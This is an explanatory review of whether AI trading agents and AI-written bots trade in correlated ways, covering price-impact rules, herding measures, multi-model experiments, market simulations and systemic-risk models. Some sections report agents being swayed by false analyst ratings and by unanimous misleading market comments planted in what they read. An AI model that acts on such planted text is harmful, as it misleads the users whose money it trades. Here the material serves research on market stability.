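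*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026), which concerns AI systems that manage people's wealth, gives a way to estimate the effective number from the crowd's total orders over many periods, without reading any code. The correlated crowd's net orders are typically 6,325 times the size of one account's trade, so the effective number is 20,000² divided by 6,325², or 10. With accurate totals for 250 independent days, the error would be about 9%. A broker could apply this method to the daily net orders of customers who use trading agents, as long as the accounts trade similar amounts and have no lasting tilt towards buying.

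### From net orders to prices

The best-established rule for how far an order moves a price is the square-root rule:

Price impact ≈ Y × σ_d × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the stock's daily trading volume, σ_d is its daily volatility (the usual size of its daily price change), and Y is a constant near 1. The rule describes metaorders, which are large orders that a trader splits into many small ones. Because of the square root, an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far.

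Under the rule, the crowd's $31.6 million would move the price of a small stock that trades $50 million a day with 3% volatility by 3% × √0.632, or about 2.4%. If the accounts were independent, the price would move by about 0.36%. A very large stock that trades $10 billion a day with 2% volatility would move by 2% × √0.00316, or about 0.1%, which would be hard to distinguish from the day's ordinary changes.

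There is good evidence that the market treats orders from many unrelated traders much like one trader's split order. Bucci and colleagues tested this on 7.7 million orders that US institutions placed between January 2007 and June 2010. They compared two ways of estimating the total impact, which were to add up each order's separate impact, or to add up the orders first and then take the square root. The second fitted better, so the price responds to net orders, however many investors they come from. The two methods give very different results for many small orders. By the square-root rule, a single $5,000 purchase moves the small stock by 0.03%, and adding up the separate impacts of 6,325 such purchases would give an implausible 190%. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) supports the same conclusion. Its method assigns anonymous public trades to imaginary traders, and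 the resulting metaorders also follow the square-root rule.

The crowd's trades can move the price far more than an individual trader's own order. An account that buys when ρ = 0.1 has a 66% chance of being on the majority's side. On average, the small stock therefore moves about 0.75% in the direction of the account's trade that day, about 25 times the move its own order would cause. Similarly, in Bucci and colleagues' data, the measured impact of tiny orders did not shrink to zero because other institutions were trading in the same direction.

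The 2.4% figure is an extrapolation, because $31.6 million is 63% of the small stock's daily volume and the rule held reasonably well in the institutional data for orders between 0.1% and 10%. On a day when the crowd leans towards buying, its purchases alone come to $66 million, more than the stock's entire usual volume. Above 10%, measured impact levelled off or fell, though Bucci and colleagues suspect that this reflects how traders adjust to prices while trading. The rule is safer to apply at 10% of volume, which the crowd reaches at a correlation of only about 0.0025. The price then moves by roughly 1%.

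The constant is uncertain too. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) estimates it at 0.69 for Apple, or 0.34 after correcting for bias. These values would cut the impact on the very large stock to between 0.04% and 0.08%. The rule also describes averages, so other trading and news can easily hide the effect on any one day. In Bucci and colleagues' best fit, net institutional orders explained less than half a percent of the variation in daily price moves.

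Speed is a bigger problem in applying the rule to bots. Under the rule, slow and fast orders of the same size have the same impact, but Bucci and colleagues excluded orders completed in two minutes or less. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) reports, from Tokyo Stock Exchange data, that the rule works even for the small pieces of a large order, if the market has enough time to absorb them. Thousands of bots hitting the same stop-loss within a second don't leave that time. Calculating the impact order by order from market depth is a better guide in that case, and it can give a much larger initial price move.

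Researchers also disagree about why the rule holds, which affects whether it would still hold for a new group of traders. Bonart recently proposed that the market adapts to each investor's regular stream of orders, so that prices remain unpredictable. Bouchaud, Mastromatteo and Tóth (2026), in *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law*, object that the market would have to identify who sent each anonymous trade, and they favour a mechanical explanation based on the volumes traded. If Bonart is right, the rule depends on traders' habits, and *Diffusive Market Impact* (2026) warns that an impact law estimated under one pattern of orders may change when the pattern does. Many new bots with the same trading habit could change that pattern.

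The choice of formula also matters for simulations. The simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* uses a linear price rule, so doubling net orders doubles the price change. Under the square-root rule, doubling them would increase the price change by only 41%. Neither rule is plainly wrong, and *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) tries to reconcile the square-root rule for metaorders with the linear link between total order imbalance (purchases minus sales, usually as a share of their sum) and average price changes.

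### Measuring herding in real trades

Researchers who have records of individual trades often use a measure that Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny introduced in 1992. For each stock and period, it is:

Herding = |B/N − p| − the value of |B/N − p| expected by chance

N is now the number of traders in the group who traded that stock, B is how many of them were net buyers, and p is the share of buyers across all stocks. If 60 of 100 traders buy a stock and p is 50%, the first term is 10%. A hundred coin tosses would differ from an even split by 4 percentage points on average, so the score is 6%, or roughly six more traders on one side than chance would produce. If 6 of 10 traders buy, the first term is again 10%, but the chance term is 12.3%, so the score is −2.3%. The 20,000 accounts at ρ = 0.1 would score about 15.5%.

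Real retail crowds have scored lower. Between February 1998 and May 2000, Dorn and colleagues studied more than 37,000 clients of a German discount broker that gave no investment advice. The average score was 4.8% for daily trading and 8.3% for quarterly trading. In a typical stock on a typical day, 54.3% of the clients were on the same side, and their net orders averaged close to 1% of the stock's total market volume.

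The correlation (ρ) implied by a given score depends on how many people traded. A score of 4.8% means a ρ of about 0.19 if only two people traded the stock, and about 0.01 if thousands did and one shared signal moved them. Jurkatis (2022), in *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure*, simulated trading in which nobody copied anyone and each stock had its own probability of attracting buyers. The average score was 2.6% with 10 traders per stock and 5.6% with 100. When some traders did herd, the measure understated the herding by 20% to 100%.

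The measure also cannot separate imitation from common response. People who copy one another, people whose bots share a rule, and people who independently read the same accurate news can all produce the same count of buyers. Because the measure counts traders within a period, it gives the same score whether the purchases arrive in one second or over a whole day.

Subtracting p can also hide correlated buying caused by AI assistants. If assistants persuaded 95% of their users to buy, whichever stock they asked about, p would be 95%, every stock's share of buyers would be close to p, and the score would be near zero even though almost everyone was buying. A shared tendency to recommend buying is plausible, given that Zhang's three models nearly always agreed on a purchase.

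## Do different AI models make the same trades?

Trading agents leave no strategy code to compare, so researchers have to compare their decisions. Agents that run on different companies' models could place the same trades because the models respond to the same information in similar ways (common response) or because they follow other traders they can see (herding). Researchers test for common response by questioning models separately, and for herding by showing a model what others have done. So far, models agree a great deal when questioned separately, and they follow other traders less than people do.

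### Seven models in 64 market situations

Language models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 300 models and found that when two of them both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models that err independently would match in only a third of those cases. According to Zhang, the overlap was greatest among the larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

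*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard, tests whether the same is true of trades. The researchers described 64 invented market situations to seven models, varying the gap between the share price and its fair value, the recent price movement, the volatility and the analysts' opinions. Each model chose an order five times for each situation, and the researchers averaged the five orders.

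Some agreement between models is unsurprising. If a share is worth $120 and sells for $100, any competent trader buys it, and the purchase pushes the price towards fair value. To separate out this kind of agreement, Ross and colleagues fitted a straight line for each model, predicting its order from the gap between value and price. Suppose the line predicts two shares for every dollar of gap, which is 40 shares here. If the model buys 55, perhaps because the price has been rising, mispricing doesn't explain the other 15. The researchers then measured how closely these unexplained amounts moved together across situations for each of the 21 pairs of models.

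More capable models had more correlated remainders. The researchers measured capability by scores on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, and by ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Capability strongly predicted a pair's correlation on either measure (p ≤ 0.001). A pair's average capability and whether the two models came from the same company together explained 58% of the variation between pairs when capability was measured by exam scores, and 48% when it was measured by Arena ratings.

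A single model's remainder had a variance of 0.021. Averaging more models could not bring the variance below 0.010, because the part the models share doesn't cancel out. Dividing 0.010 by 0.021 gives an average correlation of about 0.48. By the formula for the effective number of traders, an unlimited number of such models would therefore count as about two independent ones.

Individual users' agents would probably be less alike than this, because averaging five answers removes much of the randomness in a model's output. If randomness adds as much variance to a single answer as the model's stable tendencies do, a correlation of 0.48 between averaged answers would correspond to only about 0.29 between single ones.

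The link with capability may be weaker than it looks. Less capable models may answer more erratically, which would lower their correlation with other models. The 21 pairs also come from only seven models, so they provide less information than 21 independent observations would.

The remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views, so it isn't a pure measure of error. If every model stops increasing its orders once the gap is large, the straight line will fit all of them badly in the same places, which alone would make their remainders correlate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that capable models react alike to the same description of a market, but weaker evidence that they share mistakes.

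### Three models' calls on real stocks

Zhang's ledger has the advantage of using live decisions about real companies. Between 17 February and 24 November 2026, Zhang's system collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed stocks, mostly in technology. No model saw the others' answers. All three gave a Buy or Sell call on the same stock on the same day 189 times.

Zhang counted a market as calm if the Nasdaq-100 had not fallen over roughly the previous month. In calm markets, 97.0% of these three-way calls were unanimous Buys, compared with 95.6% after a fall.

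A call counted as correct if the share price moved in the predicted direction over roughly the next month. A majority vote of the three models was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as the average model (60.1%). Voting would have raised accuracy to 64.9% if the models' errors had been independent, but it didn't help because the errors had a correlation of 0.96.

That correlation is limited evidence about how the models reason, because whenever all three output Buy, they are all right or all wrong, however they got there. Three programs that printed "Buy" every day would have an error correlation of 1. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected when each model outputs Buy most of the time. It was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But kappa depends heavily on the rare Sells, and only six of the 161 joint calls for which Zhang could score the outcome and classify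 the market included a Sell from any model.

The ledger also leaves out much of the disagreement, because Zhang didn't count a Hold as a call. DeepSeek issued a Buy or Sell 746 times, and in about three-quarters of those cases at least one of the other two models made no call. Sells made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls but at most 4% of its calls in the 161 cases where all three models made one, so most of its Sells came when Claude or Gemini made no call. The 97.0% figure doesn't reflect cases where an owner whose agent follows DeepSeek would have been selling while the owner of a Claude agent did nothing.

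| Model | Sells, share of all calls | Buys in calm markets | Buys after a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.8% | 100% | 98% |
| Gemini | 8.5% | 97% | 88% |
| DeepSeek | 27.5% | 82% | 68% |

The last two columns cover only the calls that Zhang could score. In these, the models diverged after the market had fallen, when about a third of DeepSeek's calls were to sell and Claude kept making buy calls. If users had traded on those calls, some DeepSeek users would have been selling to Claude users.

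It also isn't clear that the models were unusually bullish. Zhang's own calls on the same stocks were 830 Buys and 3 Sells. The stocks rose over the following month in 53% of the calm cases and 62% of the cases after a fall, so buying was right more often than not. One person chose the stocks and designed the system, and the period contains only one sell-off. A list with more banks, retailers and struggling companies might have produced more Sells and more disagreement.

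### Whether mixing providers helps

Ross and colleagues found little sign that each company's models have their own habits. Such habits would make a crowd that used several companies' assistants less correlated than one that used a single assistant. Once they allowed for capability, two models from the same company were not significantly more correlated than two from different companies (p = 0.39 with Arena ratings and 0.28 with exam scores). Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers doesn't address the main cause of the correlation, because strong models from different companies resemble each other more than weak models from the same company do.

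The test of the provider effect was weak, however. The paper's appendix lists eight models, two each from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but only seven took part in the experiment. Whichever seven they were, only three of the 21 pairs came from the same company. With so few, the researchers could have detected only a very large effect, so mixing providers may still have a moderate benefit.

Other evidence is divided. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues ran experimental markets, some in which all the traders used one model and others in which several models competed. The models' trading strategies varied less than those of human traders. But a 2026 survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, describes a simulation, StockAgent, in which changing the underlying model changed how the market behaved. In the simulated market in Lopez Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?*,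 similar prompts produced correlated behaviour. If prompts matter that much, two people who paste the same popular prompt into different companies' assistants may still make similar trades.

Using several providers would also limit the effect of a model update or failure, which would change only one company's agents at a time.

### What models do when they can see other traders

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2026) repeats an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 finance professionals in London, but uses language models as the traders. Hansen and Lee are economists in the Federal Reserve System.

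In the experiment, an asset is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader privately sees a coloured signal that points to the true value 70% of the time. The traders act one at a time, and everyone sees whether each earlier trader bought, sold or did nothing. Before learning the colour, a trader states what they would do on a good signal and on a bad one. Hansen and Lee call it rational to buy on a good signal and sell on a bad one, because the trader is using their own information. A trader who would make the same trade on either signal is ignoring that information, and is herding in the narrow sense if the trade also matches the majority of earlier ones.

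In one version, the price fully reflects earlier trades, and following one's own signal is always best. The models followed their own signal in 61% of decisions and the professionals in 46%. The models would have made the same trade on either signal in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. In all of that 9%, the models were trading against the majority.

In the other version, the market maker who sets the price doesn't know whether anything has happened to the asset, so the price moves too little and following the crowd can be profitable. Suppose the earlier trades were buy, buy, sell, no trade, buy, buy, and the price has reached only 62. A trader who knows that the earlier buyers almost certainly had signals can work out that the asset is worth 96 on average after a good signal and 83 after a bad one, so buying is right in both cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left the earlier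 trades out of its calculation, valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and would have sold on the bad signal.

| Second version: what the trader would do | Professionals | Models | Models with added guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on a good signal, sell on a bad one | 50.9% | 97.4% | 18.7% |
| Trade on one signal, do nothing on the other | 20.1% | 2.6% | 21.9% |
| Make the same trade on either signal | 12.0% | 0% | 59.5% |
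| … of which with the majority | 6.2% | 0% | 47.4% |
| Do nothing on either signal | 16.5% | 0% | 0% |

For the last column, Hansen and Lee added guidance to the prompt on how to make the most profitable decision. The models then followed the majority in nearly half of all decisions, and each time it was the profitable choice. They had acted independently partly because they failed to draw conclusions from other people's trades, and a few lines of instruction changed that. A company that built such guidance into a trading product would make all its users' agents start herding at once.

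The models' reasoning was also less robust than one might expect from the 97.4%. When green stood for good news and red for bad, they followed their signals 98.5% of the time. When the colours were swapped, they did so 50.8% of the time, and in a quarter of decisions they got both signals backwards. Hansen and Lee used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Stronger models have since replaced all four.

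Those four models differed widely, so the choice of provider mattered a great deal in this experiment. In its first version, Llama followed its signal in 98% of decisions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 37% and Nova Pro in 38%. An example in an earlier draft by Hansen and Lee shows how this leads to opposite trades. After two purchases and four sales, the price had dropped to 15.52. Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated that the asset was worth 30 even after a bad signal, so it bought. Llama, which almost always treated the asset as worthless after a bad signal, sold in such situations.

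A different experiment had a result consistent with the first version's. Garcia (2026) gave model agents signs that a stock was going viral, which usually makes people buy more of it, but the agents' demand fell by 45%.

### Copying an analyst's opinion

Models are less independent when they read someone else's opinion. In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) collected 8,868 analysts' reports on companies from Yahoo Finance. The first sentence of each report gives the analyst's rating as bullish, neutral or bearish. They showed models the reports as written, without the first sentence, and with a false rating in its place. They then asked each model for its own rating.

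OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4% of the time even when the rating was removed from the analyst's report, because the rest of the report argues for the same view. With the rating included, agreement rose to 94.6%. Most models agreed more when they saw the rating, and the weakest models changed the most. Across models, agreement ranged from 57% to 91% without the rating and from 78% to 98.5% with it, so seeing the same rating made models from different companies more alike.

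The false ratings give a clearer measure of copying. GPT-5 adopted the false rating 33.5% of the time, Claude 4 Sonnet 35.9% and GPT-4 48.8%. Across all the models, the rate ranged from about 11% to 60% and had no strong link to model size. When GPT-5 saw no rating, it disagreed with the analyst only 12.6% of the time, so it could have reached the false rating by its own judgement in at most 12.6% of cases. The false sentence must account for most of the rest.

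Copying the analysts' ratings didn't make the models more accurate. Hu and Zhao derived the correct rating from how each share later performed, and the analysts were right about 33% of the time. When they could see the analyst's rating, nearly all the models scored between 32% and 34%. Someone who answered "neutral" every time would have scored 40%.

The models in the two studies saw different kinds of evidence, which may explain why the result seems to contradict Hansen and Lee's. Hansen and Lee's models saw only a list of purchases and sales, from which they would have had to infer what other traders knew. In 63% of their explanations, the models worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, and in fewer than 10% they considered the market trend. An analyst's rating requires no such inference because it is already in the form of the answer the model has to give. Retail traders'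 agents are likely to see both kinds of evidence. These results suggest that an agent that reads forums and news summaries would be more prone to follow others than one that sees only prices and trades.

### Why less herding can mean more common response

Hansen and Lee gave every trader in their experiment a separate signal, so a model that relied on its own signal would often trade differently from the others. Retail traders' agents mostly use the same free prices and headlines, so their inputs are less independent.

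Suppose 20,000 agents always follow their own signal and never look at anyone else's trades. If each receives a separate signal that is right 70% of the time, two agents will be on the same side 58% of the time, which is a correlation of 0.16. If they all receive the same signal, they will all be on the same side, and the correlation will be 1. Herding in the narrow sense is zero in both cases, and the agents follow the same rule, so the correlations differ only because of where the agents get their information.

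Hansen and Lee acknowledge this limit. They define herding more narrowly than much of the debate about AI does, and they leave the effects of many traders using the same models to future research. Economists call it "spurious herding" when people act alike because their information happens to coincide.

*Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets* isolates the effect of shared information. Its agents trade on the same market data and can't communicate, and the experiment varies only the fraction of retrieved documents they have in common. According to its title, shared information induces herding, though under the definitions used here that would be common response. Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026) also uses "herd" broadly. Zhang describes it as a stress test that replays market events and checks whether several model instances herd when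 they receive similar prompts and market signals. Those instances could all buy without any of them following another.

Agents that trade against the crowd can still make the same trades as each other. If every agent cuts its demand when a stock goes viral, as Garcia's did, they all move in the same direction. Similarly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought at 15.52 against the majority, and any other agents that put the value at 30 would buy at that price for the same reason.

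Less herding would still remove one source of instability. When people imitate each other, a few chance purchases early on can lead to many more. Agents that ignore the trading history would not amplify those purchases. They would move together when shared information arrives, and the size of that movement would depend on how many of them interpret it the same way.

Nobody seems to have measured whether AI agents trading real money make the same trades. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study of live agent trading that used the Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny herding measure or calculated the correlation between agents' positions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), another review, warns that agents with similar training data and reasoning may converge on similar strategies, but it treats the consequences as plausible risks.

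### From daily decisions to code that a model writes once

In these experiments, the models make every trading decision themselves rather than writing a bot's code once. Lopez Lira notes that trading by language models looks different from classic algorithmic trading because it has no clear rules or objective.

Some of the findings can't apply to fixed code. A bot that reads only prices will not copy an analyst's rating or detect that a stock is going viral. It also can't herd in the narrow sense of setting aside its own information to follow others, because it has none. A golden-cross bot does buy after other people's purchases have raised the price, but Hansen and Lee classify behaviour that depends only on past prices as momentum rather than herding.

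Bots could be more or less correlated than the agents in the experiments, depending largely on how people set them up. Identical bots that start at the same time on the same stock have a correlation of 1. But in the experiments, every model was given the same situation or the same stocks, while bot owners may choose different ones, which could make their bots less correlated.

The finding about capability is the most likely to carry over to trading code. If stronger models respond similarly to the same market description, they may also choose the same rule when asked for "a profitable trading bot". The coding-contest results fit this idea, since pooling 24 models' solutions added little variety. The results from the six models that were given only a goal and wrote their own strategies fit it less well, because each model kept its own level of risk. A model that almost never answers "Sell"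 might also tend to write bots that buy and later close their positions but never bet on a price fall. Many textbook rules already work that way, so it would be hard to tell whether such a bot reflected the model's habit or the convention.

In a direct test, researchers would ask several models for daily calls on a list of stocks and for a program to trade the same list, then compare the trades. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, has a related project, *Project Logos*, that aims to observe language-model agents in a simulated market, compare them with agents that follow simple fixed rules, and identify what makes their behaviour correlated. For retail bots, this comparison would be most useful if the fixed rules came from code that AI assistants had written.

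## When shared trading steadies prices and when it distorts them

Suppose a pension fund has to sell a large block of shares, which pushes the price from $50 to $49 and triggers the two thousand bots that buy after a 2% fall. Nothing about the company has changed, so $49 is too low. The bots' purchases help bring the price back, and their owners earn the difference. Now suppose the price drops to $49 because the company has lost its biggest customer and is now worth $40 a share. The bots send the same orders, but this time the purchases delay the fall, and the owners lose 18% when the price reaches $40.

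The bots' actions have a correlation of 1 in both cases. Correlation determines how strongly a crowd moves the price, but whether it steadies or distorts the price depends on whether the shared rule is right about the share's value at that moment.

When many traders use rules that buy rising shares, their own purchases strengthen the buy signal. A golden-cross bot buys after a rise, its order raises the price a little more, and the higher price can trigger other bots. Together, these traders can push the price well above the share's value, even if good news justified the first part of the rise.

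### Agents with a good estimate of value

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* includes a simulated market for a single share, separate from the panel of 64 situations. Ross and colleagues set the share's true value at $100, raised it to $120 a third of the way through 100 rounds, and cut it to $90 after two-thirds. Language-model agents traded alongside "noise traders", whose orders were random and averaged zero. In each round, an agent saw the current and recent prices, its own cash and shares, and an imprecise estimate of the true value. It then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade. The price followed this rule:

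New price = old price + δ × (shares bought − shares sold) / N

N is the number of traders, and δ sets how strongly the price responds to their orders, so a low δ means a deep market. If 100 traders buy 300 more shares than they sell and δ is 0.2, the price rises by 0.2 × 300/100, or $0.60.

The researchers measured tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value. The error fell steadily for all three models as agents replaced noise traders. When agents made up the whole market, it was about $1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet scores highest of the three on general ability, but it left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously. Its agents bought about 1.15 shares for each dollar of underpricing, compared with 1.25 for Haiku and 1.51 for Gemini.

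Larger orders helped because they closed more of the gap between price and value each round, but under the price rule they would stop helping once they pushed the price past value. If every agent buys 1.51 shares per dollar of underpricing and δ is 0.2, each round closes about 30% of the gap. If δ is 1, as in a much thinner market, each round closes 151% of it. A share that was $20 too cheap becomes about $10 too expensive, and the price swings above and below value before it settles. Above a δ of about 1.3, each swing would be larger than the last. These values of δ are illustrative, but they show that a crowd with an accurate estimate of value can still destabilise a price if its orders are too big for the market.

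Volatility rose with the agents' share of the market in a later version of the experiment, even when the agents were trading in the right direction. Ross and colleagues describe the first version's results as mixed, with better prices on average but greater instability at the peaks. Some of the extra volatility is harmless, because a price that follows a jump in value has to move more than one that ignores it.

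The comparison with noise traders also favors the agents. Noise traders know nothing about the share, so almost anyone trading on even a rough estimate of its value would improve the price. Most AI-written retail bots have no such estimate, since they trade on indicators such as RSI and moving averages, which are calculated only from past prices. The result shows that models can use information about value when someone supplies it, but it is weak evidence about bots that never receive any.

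### The same agents with misleading news

Ross and colleagues then added eight short market comments to what every agent read in each round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and pointed in different directions, and every order still pushed the price towards the true value. In the misleading version, all eight comments claimed that the displayed estimate overstated the share's value by 25–30% and told agents to trade on the lower figure.

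Suppose the true value has just risen to $120 and the price is still $100. An agent that trusts the comments estimates the value at between $92 and $96, so it sells a share it should buy. All the agents read the same comments, so their mistakes don't cancel out. The proportion of orders in the right direction fell from 100% to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. Tracking error rose with the agents' share of the market and reached five to seven times the baseline when no noise traders were left.

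The size of that multiple is doubtful. According to the paper's discussion, the baseline is the market with only noise traders. A price that stayed at $100 would be off by $10 on average, so the multiple would imply errors of $50 to $70. Agents who took 25–30% off the true value and traded the price down to that level would be wrong by only $20 to $30. Either the agents sold far below their own mistaken estimates, or the multiple is relative to the much smaller error under neutral comments. In both cases, the agents made prices less accurate than random trading did.

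The test is also extreme, because the comments were unanimous, never stopped, and attacked the exact number that agents relied on. A retail trader's agent would usually read a mix of opinions. But a false story that spreads through the forums and news summaries many agents read could have a weaker form of the same effect. In Hu and Zhao's experiment, a single false analyst rating swayed GPT-5 about a third of the time.

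### What a market with one share leaves out

Everyone in this market trades the same share, so the simulation assumes the overlap that is in doubt for retail bots. It also can't show whether losses on one stock spread to others, for example when people who lose money sell other stocks to raise cash.

The simulated market maker, a dealer who stands ready to buy and sell, always keeps its buying and selling prices 0.5% apart. Real dealers often widen that gap or pull back from trading when orders all arrive on one side, which would make a crowd's mistakes more costly. But the simulation also leaves out professional investors, who would notice a share worth $120 selling for $95 and buy it. They would limit the pricing error as long as they had enough money and were not relying on the same comments.

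Each run also used only one model, and the researchers repeated each condition just three to five times. They did not test how the results change with the number of traders.

### Do model agents inflate bubbles?

Lopez Lira ran a more realistic simulated market with eight GPT-4o agents. The share was always worth $28, because it paid an expected dividend of $1.40 per round while cash earned 5% (1.40 / 0.05 = 28). Two agents had no special instructions, two believed that prices should be higher, two were market makers and two were speculators. When the price started at $14, it climbed towards $28 within 15 rounds. When it started at $56, it stayed far too high, and so did many agents' estimates of the share's value.

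The agents therefore corrected a low price but not a high one. The mix of agents may explain some of this, because two of the eight were told to be optimistic and none were told to be pessimistic.

The agents also generally kept to their prompts when doing so lost money, whereas a person who describes themselves as a momentum trader might stop after a few bad weeks. Lopez Lira warns that many agents with similar models and prompts could therefore react in unison and destabilise prices. The warning is plausible, but it is an inference from how closely the agents followed instructions, and the published runs do not measure the correlation between agents.

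Other simulations have produced conflicting results about bubbles. Henning and colleagues used a standard laboratory market in which human traders often push a share far above its known value before it crashes. Their language-model traders did not reliably produce such large bubbles. This fits Hansen and Lee's suggestion that relying on AI advice could reduce bubbles caused by herding. But Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, found that model agents in a simulated auction predicted that recent price changes would continue, and that the resulting market behaved much as human markets do in classic experiments. They could make the bubbles significantly larger or smaller by changing the prompts. A prompt that thousands of traders copy could therefore matter as much as the model that runs it.

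### When a wrong price changes what a company is worth

In the simulations so far, the true value doesn't depend on the price. In practice, a falling share price can make it harder for a company to borrow or raise money, which reduces what the company is worth. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, build a mathematical model around this feedback. It describes institutional investors, such as fund managers, rather than retail traders. Its central quantity is the coupling, r:

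r = φρβ / λ′

| Symbol | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| φ | Proportion of investors who trade on AI signals | 0.70 |
| ρ | Weight of the error that all AI signals share | 0.60 |
| β | Fraction of a pricing error that passes into the true value each period | 0.28 |
| λ′ | How far the price moves for each unit of net orders | 0.34 to 0.78, implied by the estimates of r |

In this model, each AI investor sees the true value plus two errors, one shared with every other AI investor and one of their own. ρ is the weight on the shared error, not the pairwise correlation used elsewhere. If both kinds of error have the same variance, two investors' errors have a correlation of ρ², which is 0.36 here.

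Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $90 because AI investors made the same mistake. With β at 0.28, the company's value falls by 28% of the $10 error, to $97.20. When developers retrain the AI systems on the new data, the lower value makes the original mistake look partly correct, and the systems' next signals are more pessimistic.

The coupling is the fraction of each loss that returns as a further loss. An initial loss of 1 leads to another of r, then r², and so on, and the total is 1/(1−r):

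| r | Multiplier, 1/(1−r) | Total fall after an initial 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 12.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50% |

As r approaches 1, the total grows without limit. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54 and makes extreme losses 18–54% larger.

The estimate of β is the weakest input here. If β is zero, r is zero and the model has no amplification, although the shared errors still make prices more volatile. Meng and Chen estimate β from how slowly the gap between prices and analysts' estimates of value closes, but acknowledge that slow learning by investors alone would produce the same pattern. For bots that trade a large company's shares for a few days, β is probably close to zero, since a brief dip in Apple's price hardly affects its business. It could be larger for a small company that pays its bills by selling new shares.

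λ′ measures price impact, so a low value means a deep market. In the model, λ′ falls as more investors use AI, because the market maker can partly predict their orders. Meng and Chen describe this as an erosion of market depth, but by their own definition the market has become deeper. Dividing by λ′ also means that a deeper market amplifies losses more, whereas one would expect shared orders to do more damage where they move the price further. The claim that risk accelerates with AI adoption depends on this division, since r would rise only in proportion to φ if λ′ were fixed.

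Meng and Chen's evidence on adoption is also indirect, because they infer φ partly from the growing similarity of institutions' portfolios, the same trend they want AI adoption to explain. In quarterly filings by large US fund managers, the overlap between managers' ten biggest holdings rose from 38% before late 2016 to 52% afterwards. AI may have contributed, but so may index investing and the growth of a few technology companies. They check for both explanations and present their causal evidence as suggestive.

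The remaining assumptions are standard simplifications, such as that orders rise in proportion to the perceived mispricing and that the market maker earns no profit on average.

Trend-following bots could produce the same multiplier without affecting the company's value. If each $1 rise triggers enough purchases to raise the price by another 50 cents, an initial $1 rise becomes $2. Meng and Chen note that any feedback loop gives a multiplier of this form. But nobody in their model buys a share merely because it has risen, so the model's result for β = 0 doesn't rule out amplification by such bots.

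Their model also suggests that calm prices are poor evidence of safety. When nearly everyone uses similar AI signals, everyday volatility can be lower than in a mixed market while the worst days are worse. In a simulation with 500 institutions, the deepest fall was 13.8% when 10% of them used AI with weakly related signals (ρ = 0.3) and 39.8% when 90% used AI with strongly related signals (ρ = 0.7).

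### What a shared strategy costs its users

A crowd can hurt its own members even if prices stay close to value. In the earlier example of 20,000 accounts, the small stock moved an average of about 0.75% in the direction of each account's trade. An account whose backtest shows a 1% profit per trade would lose about three-quarters of that profit by buying at the higher price. Selling at the same time as everyone else would reduce the profit further.

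The Minority Game is a simple model of this problem. In each round, an odd number of players simultaneously choose side A or side B. Players on the less popular side gain a point, and the others lose one. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) uses the game to examine how much a better AI model is worth once competitors also have it.

They divide the players into users of a weaker model and users of a stronger, "frontier" one. Weaker players are slightly predictable and lean towards one side, choosing it with probability ½ + ε. Each frontier player detects the lean and picks the opposite side with probability q. While frontier players are rare, they mostly win. But as their number grows, they become the crowd on the side they are trying to reach. The advantage disappears when their share of all players is:

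f* = 2ε / (2ε + 2q − 1)

With ε = 0.1 and q = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25. Suppose 250 of about 1,000 players use the frontier model. On average, 450 of the 750 weaker players choose A and 300 choose B, while 50 of the frontier players choose A and 200 choose B, so each side has 500. If a few more players used the frontier model, B would become the majority and most frontier players would lose.

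With a better model, the threshold is lower. If q rises to 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.2, because frontier players are more likely to be on the same side.

Beyond the threshold, the outcome depends on whether frontier players take each other into account. If they all keep applying the same rule, their average result in this example falls from +0.6 points per round to −0.6, while the weaker players' average rises from −0.2 to +0.2. If they could instead split perfectly between the two sides, they would keep an edge that shrinks as their share grows. At a share of one half, they would gain 0.2 points per round while the weaker players lost 0.2.

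Chong and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 11 agents, using Gemini 3.1 Pro as the frontier model and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the weaker one. The agents saw the winning sides of the last three rounds along with their own choices and results, but didn't know which models the others used. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the analysis covered the last 50. In the condition with randomness, every agent also received a private random number each round.

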